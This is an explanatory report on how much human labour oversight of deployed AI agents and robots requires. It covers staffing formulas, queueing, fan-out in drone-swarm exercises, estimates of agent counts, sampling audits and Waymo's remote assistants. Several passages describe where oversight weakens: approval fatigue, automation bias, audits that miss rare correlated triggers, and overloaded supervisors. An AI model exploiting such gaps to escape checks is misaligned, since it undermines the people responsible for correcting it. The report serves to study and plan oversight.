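# Who supervises, audits and repairs deployed AI systems, and how many of them people can oversee

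## What supervising AI systems involves and how to calculate the work

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means deciding what AI systems are for, watching them as they run, checking what they produce and stepping in when they fail. This work has grown harder since companies and governments began to run AI agents, which carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a browser, a terminal or a company's own software. An agent may edit files, send messages or move money before anyone looks, whereas a chatbot gives its user an answer to read.

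Laws and company guidelines commonly call for a "human in the loop". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces this demand through the European Union's AI Act and the guidance of AI companies, and argues that having an overseer does not make the oversight reliable. Part of the difficulty is that a person has a fixed number of hours, and each running system takes up some of them. Researchers in queueing theory, robotics and industrial quality control developed ways to calculate this kind of workload long before AI agents existed.

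### Four jobs

Someone has to decide which tasks an AI system gets, with what permissions, and which tasks stay with people. In a company, this is usually a manager at the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system for a purpose it has chosen. In government, it may be a minister, an agency head or a legislature. They make the decision once per use, so the amount of work hardly depends on how many copies of the system then run.

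Supervising does depend on that number. A supervisor watches or directs running systems and can step in. Waymo's remote assistants do this for its driverless taxis, and a programmer does it with a coding agent open in a window. An auditor checks a system or its outputs against a standard, usually after the fact or at intervals. A company's quality department, an outside firm or a regulator can do this. A responder contains and repairs malfunctions. The deployer's on-call engineer can switch the system off, but a lasting repair often needs the provider, the company that developed and supplies the system.

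One person may hold several of these jobs at once. Mitchell and colleagues describe the user of an agent as pursuing their own goal while also granting permissions, judging whether each step is safe and trying to foresee its consequences. In other cases, nobody is in a position to respond. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for Australia's industry department, points out that when agents from different organisations interact, failures can arise that no single organisation's controls cover.

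### Models, configured systems and instances

The number of supervisors per system depends on what counts as one system. A model is a large set of numbers, produced by training, that a computer uses to turn inputs into outputs. A configured system is a model plus the instructions, tools and permissions that someone has given it. Reid and colleagues divide an agent's surroundings into a harness, the software that turns the model's outputs into actions and feeds the results back, and a scaffold, which gives the model access to tools, memory and other services. The harness may also contain approval checkpoints, where the agent stops until a person agrees, so its settings can determine how often the agent needs a person's approval. An instance is one running copy, and a single model can have millions of instances at once.

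The distinction matters because the four jobs are done at different levels. Supervision happens instance by instance, but a repair to the model can reach every copy, and one audit of the model can inform every deployer that uses it. Repairs and audits therefore take far less work per copy than their equivalents for human workers, where retraining one clerk does nothing for the others. But an audit of the model alone does not cover what a particular deployer has connected to it, and a model that is harmless when it answers questions may be dangerous with access to a payments account.

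Copies also share faults. A correlated failure affects many systems at once because they share a model, a rule or a situation. For example, 1,000 instances might each fail once in 100 hours on average. If the failures are independent, about ten occur in a typical hour, and very rarely more than twenty. If they all have a common cause, 99 hours may pass without a failure before all 1,000 instances fail together. The average is ten an hour in both cases, so it is a poor guide to how many responders to keep on call.

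### The load formula

The oversight load of a group of systems is the number of hours of human attention it demands in a given time. Let a "request" stand for anything that needs a supervisor: an alarm, an approval, or an escalation, meaning the handing of a case from an AI system to a person. Then:

supervisors on duty = systems × requests per system-hour × hours per request ÷ share of time supervisors are busy

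Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, each agent makes a request once every ten hours, and each request takes a supervisor six minutes (0.1 hours). The requests create 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10 hours of work every hour. If the company wants its supervisors busy half the time, it needs 20 on duty, a supervision ratio of 50 agents to one person. Round-the-clock cover requires more employees, because a week has 168 hours and an employee works perhaps 40 of them. Each of the 20 posts then needs 4.2 employees, for a total of 84.

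Twice as many systems need twice as many supervisors if the other terms stay fixed, but those terms can change. If the number of agents grows tenfold while each makes a tenth as many requests, the number of supervisors needed stays the same. Whether human work grows with the number of AI systems therefore depends on whether that number rises faster than each system's reliability improves.

*Reverse to Advance* (2026), a robot-learning paper, applies the same calculation to measured times. The researchers ran one robot on four manipulation tasks and timed how long it worked and how long a person had to intervene. The person spent 21 seconds intervening for 2,472 seconds of robot time in the "Disk" task, and 42 seconds for 1,365 in the "Test Tube" task. At those rates, one operator shared by ten such robots would be busy 8.5% of the time on "Disk" and 30.8% on "Test Tube". An operator who is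 busy half the time could look after 58 robots on "Disk" or 16 on "Test Tube". These estimates extrapolate from a single robot, and the researchers warn that the averages don't give an upper limit for simultaneous alerts or for how long a robot waits.

### Why supervisors need idle time

Queueing theory explains why ten supervisors who are never idle can't replace twenty who are idle half the time. Raising the share of time that supervisors are busy is therefore a harder way to save money than it looks.

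Imagine one supervisor who takes requests in order, with requests arriving at random. Call the average handling time s and the share of time busy u. A new request finds some average number of requests ahead of it, L, and each of them takes s on average to finish, so the wait is L × s. (For the request already in progress this holds if handling times follow the exponential distribution, with many short cases and a few very long ones.) L in turn equals the arrival rate multiplied by the total time that each request spends in the system, which is its wait plus s. Since the arrival rate times s is just u, the two statements combine into wait = u × (wait + s), and hence:

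waiting time = handling time × u/(1 − u)

When a supervisor is busy 50% of the time, the average wait equals the time it takes to handle one case. At 90% the wait is nine times as long as that handling time, and at 99% it is 99 times as long. If every case took exactly the same time, the waits would be half as long but would grow in the same proportion. Waits build up because requests sometimes arrive close together by chance, and a supervisor with no spare time never clears the backlog.

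Pooling reduces waiting considerably, because when ten supervisors share one queue, a request waits only if all ten are busy. The table compares the two arrangements for six-minute requests. The right-hand column uses the Erlang C formula, which telephone engineers developed for the same problem.

| Share of time busy | Average wait, one supervisor | Average wait, ten supervisors with one queue |
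|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 minutes | 3 seconds |
| 90% | 54 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 99% | 9 hours 54 minutes | 58 minutes |

A large operation can therefore keep its staff busy for more of their time than a small one can, and its staff may grow somewhat more slowly than its fleet. This advantage depends on requests being independent of each other. In the company with 1,000 agents and 20 supervisors, a failure that makes every agent call for help at once creates 100 hours of work. The supervisors would need five hours to clear it if nothing else came in, and ten if the usual requests kept arriving.

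The harm caused by waiting for a supervisor depends on what the system does in the meantime. An agent that pauses halfway through a report loses little but time, whereas a vehicle that stops in a road junction blocks other people. Two deployers with identical loads may therefore reasonably leave their supervisors idle for very different shares of the time.

### Fan-out and the swarm exercises

Roboticists came at the problem from the other end and asked how many robots one person can run. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, use the word fan-out for that number. The idea builds on neglect time, which Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed as a measure of a robot's autonomy: how long the robot can go without attention before its performance drops too far. The formula is:

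fan-out = 1 + neglect time ÷ interaction time

where interaction time is how long each intervention takes. A robot that can run alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention gives a fan-out of ten. This is the load formula for a single supervisor who is busy 100% of the time, so it marks a ceiling and makes a poor staffing plan. (In a small group the queue cannot grow without end, because a waiting robot makes no new requests. The waiting is lost work all the same.) Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, took up the same quantities to work out how a robot's autonomy and its interface together determine what an operator can do with the time left over.

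Experiments confirm that practical capacity is below the calculated ceiling. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, simulated the control of several drones and found that predicted capacity fell by up to 67% once they counted waiting times. The main cause was loss of situation awareness, because an operator who turns to a drone has to work out what is going on before acting. Even when the drones ran themselves and needed the operator only for exceptions, this delay alone cut capacity by 36%. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo found simulation evidence that operators may be more effective below their maximum load. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that Olsen and Wood saw gains level off at about eight robots per person in a search task with simulated robots, though they expected the figure to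 vary greatly with the task. Other work put the limit at eight to twelve.

A US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) programme called OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) then went far past that limit. Two teams sent swarms of small drones and wheeled robots through mock towns on army training grounds, ending with an exercise at Fort Campbell in November 2021. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) studied the team led by the defence contractor Raytheon BBN. One commander in a virtual-reality headset loaded a mission plan and issued "tactics", such as an order to survey a building. Software then picked suitable vehicles, planned their routes and sent drones home when their batteries ran low.

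The researchers estimated the commander's workload every five seconds from heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and noise, on a scale where 60 or more counted as overload. Of 12,181 usable estimates over twelve shifts, 377 (about 3%) reached that level. Only 12 of those came from a three-and-a-half-hour shift on 14 November with more than 80 physical vehicles. Two days later, with official visitors watching and orders to keep every vehicle moving, the commander spent 16% of the first 35 minutes in overload, much of it sorting out vehicles that had blocked each other or dropped out. The longest unbroken overload of the exercise lasted four minutes and 15 seconds on 17 November, with just 30 simulated vehicles on the system, while the radio network kept failing. Later in that shift, soon after takeoff in gusty wind, drones of one older type began to fall from the sky, a correlated failure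 in which drones with the same design failed in the same conditions. The commander tried to call back every drone of that type.

Workload depended more on problems than on the number of robots. That number could rise so far because one command can direct a whole group. If a one-minute command directs 20 robots, it takes three seconds per robot, and a neglect time of nine minutes gives a fan-out of 181 instead of ten. This advantage disappears when robots need individual attention. One commander reported feeling "red lined" when he could not trust the software to pick vehicles and had to choose them one at a time.

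Several limitations weaken the main result somewhat. Adams and colleagues measured workload and did not compute a fan-out. Both commanders had helped build the system, and a newcomer might well have struggled. The 103 vehicles that one commander deployed on one day included simulated ones, which never get blocked. The shift with 140 physical vehicles had two commanders. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers estimated visual workload with a model.

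The other team, from Northrop Grumman, had one operator direct 174 physical robots (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023, *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*). That operator worked with a commander who set the plan, an engineer who monitored the robots' health, an operations officer, and eight or nine people who placed, recovered and repaired the machines. Counting the whole team, the ratio was about 14 robots per person. Taranta and colleagues expect the need for field support to shrink as hardware improves. Software agents don't need this field support, but someone still has to set the plan and watch for faults, and a supervision ratio based only on the operator omits that work.

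### Auditing by sample

The work of supervising AI systems grows with the number of systems running, unless they become more reliable. Auditing work does not have to grow with that number, because a sampling audit checks only a random part of the outputs to estimate the error rate of the whole.

If the true failure rate is p, the chance that an auditor finds no failures in n outputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. After finding none, the auditor can rule out, at 95% confidence, any failure rate that would have made this result less than 5% likely. For small p, the upper limit is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a sample of 30,000 outputs contains no failures, the auditor can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. A single failure in the sample would raise that limit to about 1 in 6,300.

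The number of checks required does not depend on the system's total output, so the same 30,000 checks are enough whether it has produced a million outputs or a billion. At two minutes each, they take 1,000 hours, or about half a working year for one person. A stricter standard takes more work. To support a failure rate below one in a million, an auditor has to check three million outputs and find no failures, which takes about 50 working years. A fixed failure rate also allows more harm as output grows, since 1 in 10,000 of a billion outputs is still 100,000 failures. A deployer that wants to hold the number of failures steady as output rises has to tighten the standard in proportion, which increases the audit work.

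The sample also has to be random, so the auditor cannot check only the cases that users complain about or that the system itself marks as doubtful. Conditions have to stay the same too, because a new version of the model, a changed instruction or a different mix of users can each make the old sample useless. A deployer that updates its system every month may therefore need a new audit every month. Even a clean sample offers little protection against rare triggers, since it will not reveal a failure that every copy shares if the situation that causes it did not arise during sampling. Finally, the auditor has to recognise failures. One who misses half of them has in effect checked 15,000 outputs, and can only support a claim that the failure rate is at most 1 in 5,000.

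### What automation leaves to people

Human attention may not be as steady as the formulas so far assume. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic reason for doubt in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial control rooms. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave people the rest, which is usually the rare and difficult work. Operators also get less practice. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise the irony, the better the automation, the more the operator's skill and grasp of the situation fade, so the operator is least prepared when it matters most.

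Bainbridge's argument changes the load formula because requests per hour and hours per request are not independent. Suppose that out of 100 requests, 90 are easy and take two minutes each, while ten are hard and take 30 minutes each, for a total of 480 minutes. If engineers then automate all the easy ones, requests fall by 90%, but the work falls by less than 40%, to 300 minutes, because the average request now takes 30 minutes instead of about five. A forecast that multiplied the new request rate by the old handling time would predict 48 minutes of work, less than a sixth of the true figure. Any loss of skill would slow people down and make the forecast even less accurate.

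How fast such skills fade among people who oversee AI agents is still uncertain. Mitchell and colleagues' position paper draws on research into older forms of automation, early studies of AI users and developers' accounts. Its proposed remedies include rotating supervisors, training them to notice fatigue and maintaining their skills in the underlying work, all of which take up working hours. If a tenth of every shift goes to practice, the deployer needs about 11% more supervisors for the same load.

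Two habits make supervisors' checks less reliable. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when it is wrong. It gets worse when people see the machine's answer before forming their own view. Approval fatigue is the loss of scrutiny that comes from having to approve many requests, and users of coding agents already complain of it. Both distort the measurements used in the load formula. If a tired supervisor approves in five seconds what used to take a minute, the recorded handling time falls to a twelfth, and a deployer that bases staffing on those records will conclude that it needs a twelfth as many people.

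## How many AI systems could be running at once

The load formula starts with the number of systems running. Nobody has a full count of the AI agents at work today, but researchers can estimate how many the available chips could run. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025), written for the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI had the hardware for about 7 million "digital workers" on tasks its models could already do. Denain, Ho and Sevilla called the calculation speculative, and their 90% confidence interval runs from 400,000 to around 300 million.

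### From chips to digital workers

The method divides the number of tokens (words or parts of words) that OpenAI's models produce in a day by the number that corresponds to one person's working day. Epoch AI estimated the daily output in two ways, using the model GPT-5 as an example.

One way to estimate the number starts from the hardware. Using press reports, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had computing power equal to about 1.1 million H100s (an Nvidia chip used as a common unit). It assumed that 44% of this, or about 480,000 H100 equivalents, ran finished models, while the rest went to training and experiments. Chips rarely reach their top speed when running a model, so Epoch AI assumed they ran at 5% to 30% of it, which gives around 10²⁵ FLOP (basic arithmetic operations) a day. GPT-5 uses an estimated 50 to 300 billion parameters for each token, with two operations per parameter, so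 it probably needs 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token. Dividing the daily FLOP by the FLOP per token gives roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

The other estimate starts from the number of messages. ChatGPT handled 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, nearly six times as many as a year earlier, so Epoch AI projected 4 billion a day for September. At 4,000 tokens per message, that is 16 trillion tokens a day. Outside software that calls the model directly might add another quarter, for a total of 20 trillion. Epoch AI combined the two estimates into a median of 19 trillion tokens a day.

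As a check, Epoch AI compared this with Google, whose models reportedly processed 980 trillion tokens in a month, or a little over 30 trillion a day. The comparison is loose. According to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), a later Google total very likely included both the text that models read and the text they write, and models generally read far more than they write.

It is much harder to say how many tokens equal a day of human work, and Epoch AI tried two ways of estimating it. One starts from the speed of human thought, around 380 words a minute, which comes to about 240,000 tokens over eight hours. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by that number gives roughly 80 million workers. But this assumes that a GPT-5 token does as much work as a token of human thought, and the ratio varies a lot with the task. In translation, for example, GPT-5 needs far fewer tokens than a person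 would at that thinking speed.

The second answer uses software tasks from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. An eight-hour day of such work needs 0.8 to 8 million tokens, so 19 trillion tokens a day would be enough to do the work of 2.4 to 24 million people.

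Epoch AI combined both answers to get its median of 7 million. That is close to the middle of the METR range on a multiplicative scale, so the thinking-speed answer seems to have widened the interval more than it moved the median. The result therefore depends heavily on one kind of work, programming, and on one model. The post's abstract gives "tens of millions", which is within the interval but above the median.

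Some earlier estimates divided computing power by the power of a human brain. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, 10²⁵ FLOP a day is enough for only about 100,000 brains. Epoch AI describes this as around 500 times smaller than its own result, but its median of 7 million is only about 70 times larger. Part of the gap arises because the brain method counts brains that run day and night. With eight-hour days, it would give about 350,000 workers, a twentieth of Epoch AI's median. The rest comes from assuming that a model needs as many operations as a brain to do the same work. Nobody has a reliable figure for the brain, and the token method avoids needing one by counting the tokens GPT-5 used on tasks it completed. For those tasks, the token method seems the better guide.

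### Workers, instances and agents

A digital worker here means the amount of work one person does in eight hours on tasks that AI can do. Seven million is more than three times the number of people who work for the world's largest employer (2.1 million). But OpenAI could not have replaced 7 million people, because their jobs also include tasks that its models could not do. Newer models still have this problem. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six of them, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own staff's tasks, and none met its standard for an employee, according to its *Our latest work*.

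The number of instances running at once is a separate quantity. Nineteen trillion tokens a day is 220 million a second. If each instance writes 35 tokens a second, about the slowest speed that Epoch AI thinks users will accept, about 6.3 million instances are writing at any moment. This is close to 7 million only by coincidence. An instance that writes around the clock produces 3 million tokens a day, which equals 0.4 to 3.8 human workdays at the METR rates. Agents write nothing while they wait for a test to run or a web page to load, so more agents can be open than are writing.

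Most of those instances would not need a supervisor either. In the estimate based on messages, 16 of the 20 trillion tokens are ChatGPT's answers, which the person who asked can read and judge. But if every digital worker were an agent, one supervisor might handle 50 of them, as in the example of the company with 1,000 agents. At that ratio, the low end of Epoch AI's interval would require 8,000 supervisors on duty and the high end 6 million, which is too wide a range for planning staffing.

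### Newer figures

Epoch AI's later work raises the estimate. According to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100 equivalents in December 2025, and roughly half of its computing that year went to running models. That is about 870,000 H100 equivalents serving users, 1.8 times the number used in the original calculation. If nothing else changed, the median estimate would rise from 7 million to about 13 million. OpenAI has committed to spending around $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

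OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of global AI computing power in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. A worldwide count of agents would therefore be several times higher than a count for OpenAI alone, although some of the other chips do unrelated work.

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated for Epoch AI how many agents could run at once worldwide. They used projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component in shortest supply, to calculate how many chips manufacturers could build from 2025 to 2027. Those chips could run 33 to 171 million agents on the most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones. Delays in building data centres could postpone this.

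The new range is much narrower than the old one, largely because it leaves out the hardest step, converting tokens into human thought. It counts agents running at once, regardless of what their work is worth. It also covers chips that will exist by the end of 2027, so the increase from 7 million to 171 million does not represent two years of growth in the same quantity. For supervision, a count of agents running at once is more useful because it can be used directly in the load formula. Agents can also run day and night. If 33 million of them ran all week, they would log as many hours as 139 million people with 40-hour jobs.

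### Agents in actual use

Known numbers of working agents are far smaller. Anthropic counted about 30,000 agents running at a time on its main internal platform in September 2026. The count covers only that platform and excludes agents run by Anthropic's customers. It also doesn't measure how many hours the agents work per hour of staff time, which depends on how people at AI companies divide their attention.

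Token budgets offer another rough measure. Epoch AI cites reports that Apple lets some software engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens, which would buy about 5 million tokens of output from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. At 35 tokens a second, that is enough to keep five agents writing for a full eight-hour day. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, and Epoch AI estimates that output made up about 1 million tokens per employee per day. That is enough to keep one agent per employee writing through the working day, though actual use must be very uneven.

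Token totals can exaggerate how much agents do. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. In August 2026, agents accounted for 7.3 trillion tokens there and human users for 1.4 trillion, on a seven-day average. But over 85% of the agents' tokens were cached text, which the model had already processed and was reading again. Without cached text, the agents' total falls to about 1.1 trillion. OpenRouter also has to guess which traffic comes from agents, using signs such as how often a user calls tools and the length of the gaps between requests.

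Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, makes 2.6 million changes a week to public projects on the software platform GitHub, or 4.5% of the total, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. This figure would be hard to convert into a number of agents, since one agent may submit a change every few minutes and another only one a day.

Surveys of companies are easier to find, but they count firms or respondents, not agents, so a firm with twenty agents can count the same as one with twenty thousand. Tom's Hardware notes that 40% of respondents at large organisations in a McKinsey survey reported scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Large organisations are those with annual revenue of at least $1 billion, and McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) had 595 respondents from them. Agents are less common within any single part of a business. Across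 organisations of every size, 12% of respondents were scaling them in IT, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*.

Anthropic's own research gives a higher figure, with 57% of organisations deploying agents for work with several stages. But Anthropic sells agents, and only 16% of organisations had extended them to processes that span several teams. The US Census Bureau asks businesses about AI in general and finds much lower use. The share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% over eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*, both from August 2026. The Census figures are compatible with McKinsey's 40%, because most American firms are small and McKinsey's figure refers to very large organisations.

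Forecasts of billions of agents often come from companies that sell agents, chips or market research, all of which benefit when people expect growth. *Agentic AI ignites efficiency race amid memory crunch* (2026), a news article on the demand for memory chips, credits one such forecast to the market research firm Statista: 28.5 million agents in use in 2025 and 2.2 billion by 2030. The number would have to grow about 2.4-fold each year, which is slower than the recent growth in computing power, so hardware alone does not rule it out. But the forecast gives no basis for estimating how many agents would need attention at the same moment, because an agent "in use" need not be running. A shop's returns assistant might count as one agent whether it works for ten minutes a day or runs as fifty instances during a sale.

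### Chips, tokens per task, price and demand

The number of agents that can run at once equals the rate at which chips produce tokens divided by the rate at which each agent uses them. The number that actually run depends on what they cost and how much work people want to give them.

Total AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Capacity to run agents has lately grown faster. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that it grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. A Russian trade-press article, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), explains that Li's index measures how many long agent requests a chip can serve at once, which depends on its memory and its links to other chips as well as its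 speed. Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips are especially good at serving such requests. But the index measures potential capacity, and in a test with one large model, Nvidia's GB300 chip achieved only about half the calculated output. Epoch AI expects growth to slow.

More tokens per task can use up this growth. Quartz (2026) reports a finding from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab that coding agents consume about 1,000 times as many tokens as ordinary chat and reasoning about code. An agent must also process its instructions, files and earlier steps before it writes anything, and the longer this input gets, the fewer agents a chip can serve. Epoch AI calculated how much text Kimi K2.6, an open model roughly as capable as GPT-5, could produce on the Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025. Those chips make up about 40% of the world's AI computing power. Dividing Epoch's results by 35 tokens a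 second per instance gives the largest number that could write at once.

| Text read for every 1,000 tokens written | Output per second | Instances writing at once |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens (general use) | 20 billion tokens | 570 million |
| 25,000 tokens (typical coding agent) | 6 billion tokens | 170 million |
| 128,000 tokens (long agent session) | 500 million tokens | 14 million |

The same chips can run 40 times as many instances for short questions as for long agent sessions, so a capacity figure for "AI agents" is incomplete without the task length.

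Epoch AI's research on the economics of AI estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, making agents worthwhile for more tasks. But demand for tokens appears to be growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to serve a model of fixed size grows 3.4-fold. Epoch AI warns that its measures of demand are imperfect and that it doesn't know how large the models serving that demand are. If the trends hold, the largest models will become more expensive to use and companies will reserve them for their most valuable work, while everyday users move to smaller models, which are improving quickly. The number of agents could then keep rising even during a shortage of computing capacity, with a growing share of them running on cheaper models.

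Cheaper tokens also make supervision a larger share of the cost of running an agent. According to Epoch AI, the tokens for GPT-5 to do an hour's worth of debugging cost $1 to $10, compared with $50 to $100 for an engineer. If the engineer spent six minutes checking the result, that would add $5 to $10. If tokens became 13 times cheaper, they would cost less than a dollar, but the check would still cost $5 to $10. A deployer that wanted to run more agents on the same budget could then save little except by spending less on checking.

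## Waymo's remote assistants and what happened when they were overloaded

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, has published the size of its fleet and the number of people on duty to help its cars, so real figures can go into the load formula. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco caused many of the cars to request help at the same time, and the assistants fell behind.

### How a car asks for help

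Much of the public detail comes from an inquiry by US Senator Edward Markey, who wrote to seven companies in February 2026. Their replies are collected in one file, which opens with Interiano (2026), *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*, and includes a letter from Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations.

Waymo's remote assistants take requests from any car, and nobody at Waymo watches a single car for its whole trip. The driving software sends a request when it encounters something ambiguous, sometimes even when it could continue on its own. Waymo's system routes the request to a free assistant certified for that kind of question, who reviews the situation, sends back information or a suggestion, and is then available for the next request. According to Waymo's letter, assistants answer within seconds on average, and the software resolves the vast majority of its requests before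 an answer arrives.

Assistants answer simple questions, such as whether a car is empty or clean, and harder ones, such as what path to take around an obstacle. They cannot steer, brake or accelerate. The car checks each suggestion against what its sensors detect and can reject it. Waymo has built one tool that comes close to remote driving. It lets specially trained staff move a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles per hour. By February 2026 they had used it only in training.

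The car's own check does not catch every bad suggestion. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the inquiry report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. The car had relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant.

A separate group, the Event Response Team, handles collisions and other emergencies. Its members are Waymo's most experienced assistants, and all work in the United States. They talk to police and passengers, arrange towing and collect the data that regulators require. In this report's terms, they are responders, and the other assistants are supervisors who act only when a car sends a request for help.

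### Forty-three cars per assistant

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported that about 70 assistants, including the Event Response Team, were on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one person for every 43 vehicles. If each round-the-clock post takes 4.2 employees, keeping 70 people on duty requires nearly 300 employees.

Seventy assistants have 252,000 seconds of attention to give in an hour. If all 3,000 cars are on the road and every assistant is always busy, each car gets an average of 84 seconds that hour. If the assistants are busy half the time, the average is 42 seconds. When some cars are parked or charging, the others can get more.

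Waymo gave over 400,000 rides a week, and 70 assistants on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours a week, so each ride could use at most 106 seconds of an assistant's time on average. That is a small fraction of the driving labour the cars replace, since a taxi driver works for the whole ride.

These figures show how much attention is available to the cars, but Waymo does not disclose how much they use. Waymo says in its letter that requests per mile have fallen materially as the software has improved. If so, its supervision work is growing more slowly than its driving, but nobody outside the company can check by how much without the request rate.

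Kyle Vogt, the chief executive of the robotaxi company Cruise, said in November 2023 that remote staff were helping its cars 2% to 4% of the time, or 72 to 144 seconds in each hour. Cruise, which General Motors later closed, had about one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars, so each assistant would have been busy 30% to 80% of the time. Waymo's staffing in 2026 could not have supported most of the 2% to 4% range. In China, the transport ministry's guidelines of December 2023 called for at least one remote operator for every three driverless taxis, which allows 20 minutes of attention per car per hour. Regulators later loosened the requirement.

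A ratio of 43 to one leaves out most of the people who keep the cars running. Waymo's letter describes the assistants as a relatively small portion of its support staff and lists mechanics, electricians, cleaners, security guards, depot managers and professional drivers who test the software. Other employees answer passengers' calls, roadside crews fetch cars that cannot move, and engineers repair the software. No company's ratio includes the police officers, firefighters and city dispatchers who also deal with stranded cars.

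### What seven companies disclosed

Markey sent questions to Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, and to May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. All seven refused to tell him how often their vehicles need human help. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and said disclosing it would let competitors judge its engineering progress. May Mobility argued that such figures would be misleading because companies do not measure them in a standard way. That is a fair objection to ranking the companies, but a regulator could resolve it by setting a standard way to measure them.

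Waymo also declined to give its ratio of assistants to vehicles. The two numbers it published give an average of 43 cars per person, but they don't show how the ratio varies. It might be 20 cars per person in a quiet hour and 80 on a Saturday evening, and the higher figure matters more for a queue.

The replies do show how differently the companies staff the job.

| Company | Where assistants work | Usual shift | One-way signal delay |
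|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | 12 hours | not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 7 hours 45 minutes | 100–140 milliseconds |
| Motional | Nevada | not disclosed | 300 to the assistant, 80 back |
| Nuro | United States | not disclosed | 200 milliseconds |
| Tesla | Texas, California | about 7.5 hours of active work | not disclosed |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | 9 hours | 150 in the US, 250 from abroad |
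| Zoox | United States | not disclosed | 333 at worst |

Waymo is the only one of these companies with remote assistants overseas. About half of its assistants work in the Philippines, and they need a Philippine driving licence but not an American one. Waymo trains them on local road rules and recertifies every assistant every six months. Tesla requires its operators to have held a US licence for at least three years, and May Mobility prefers a degree in a related field. May Mobility also gives its assistants a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work.

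Markey's office treats signal delay as a serious risk, citing research in which a delay of 300 milliseconds could make remote driving dangerous. The argument is weaker for remote assistance, because the car keeps control and can reject outdated advice. The extra delay of a tenth of a second for Waymo's assistants in the Philippines is also small compared with the seconds an assistant needs to understand a scene. The time a car spends in the queue is a bigger concern. Interiano explains that if nobody answers an Aurora truck, it should still be able to make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, but a vehicle that is safe itself can still obstruct others.

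Tesla's rules differ most from the others. As a last resort, its remote operators can drive a car directly at up to 10 miles per hour, but they can take over only when it is moving at 2 miles per hour or less. Tesla says this lets it move a badly placed car without waiting for a first responder or a Tesla employee to reach it. Remote driving also exposes the car directly to operator mistakes and signal delay. In its letter, Tesla did not answer Markey's question about crashes and near-misses in which remote assistance played a part.

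Motional's letter contains the only figures on how requests have changed. In 2022, about 90% of its remote interactions involved unusual stationary obstacles. After its engineers improved the cars' ability to change lanes and steer around things, the share fell to about 6%. Motional didn't disclose the total number of interactions, so the total workload may not have fallen. The drop in share fits Bainbridge's prediction that engineers automate the requests they understand and leave the rest to people.

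Markey asked the federal road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), to investigate. In his letter, Markey (2026) conceded that remote assistants "are not inherently unsafe" and may be an important backup. He complained about secrecy and the lack of a federal standard.

### The blackout of 20 December 2025

A fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco on the Saturday before Christmas, and traffic lights there went dark. Waymo's filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, describes what its fleet did (Waymo, 2026).

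Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that it may proceed, and waits for the reply. Waymo introduced these checks during its early deployment, when it ran fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller outages. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of a larger outage, but so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed.

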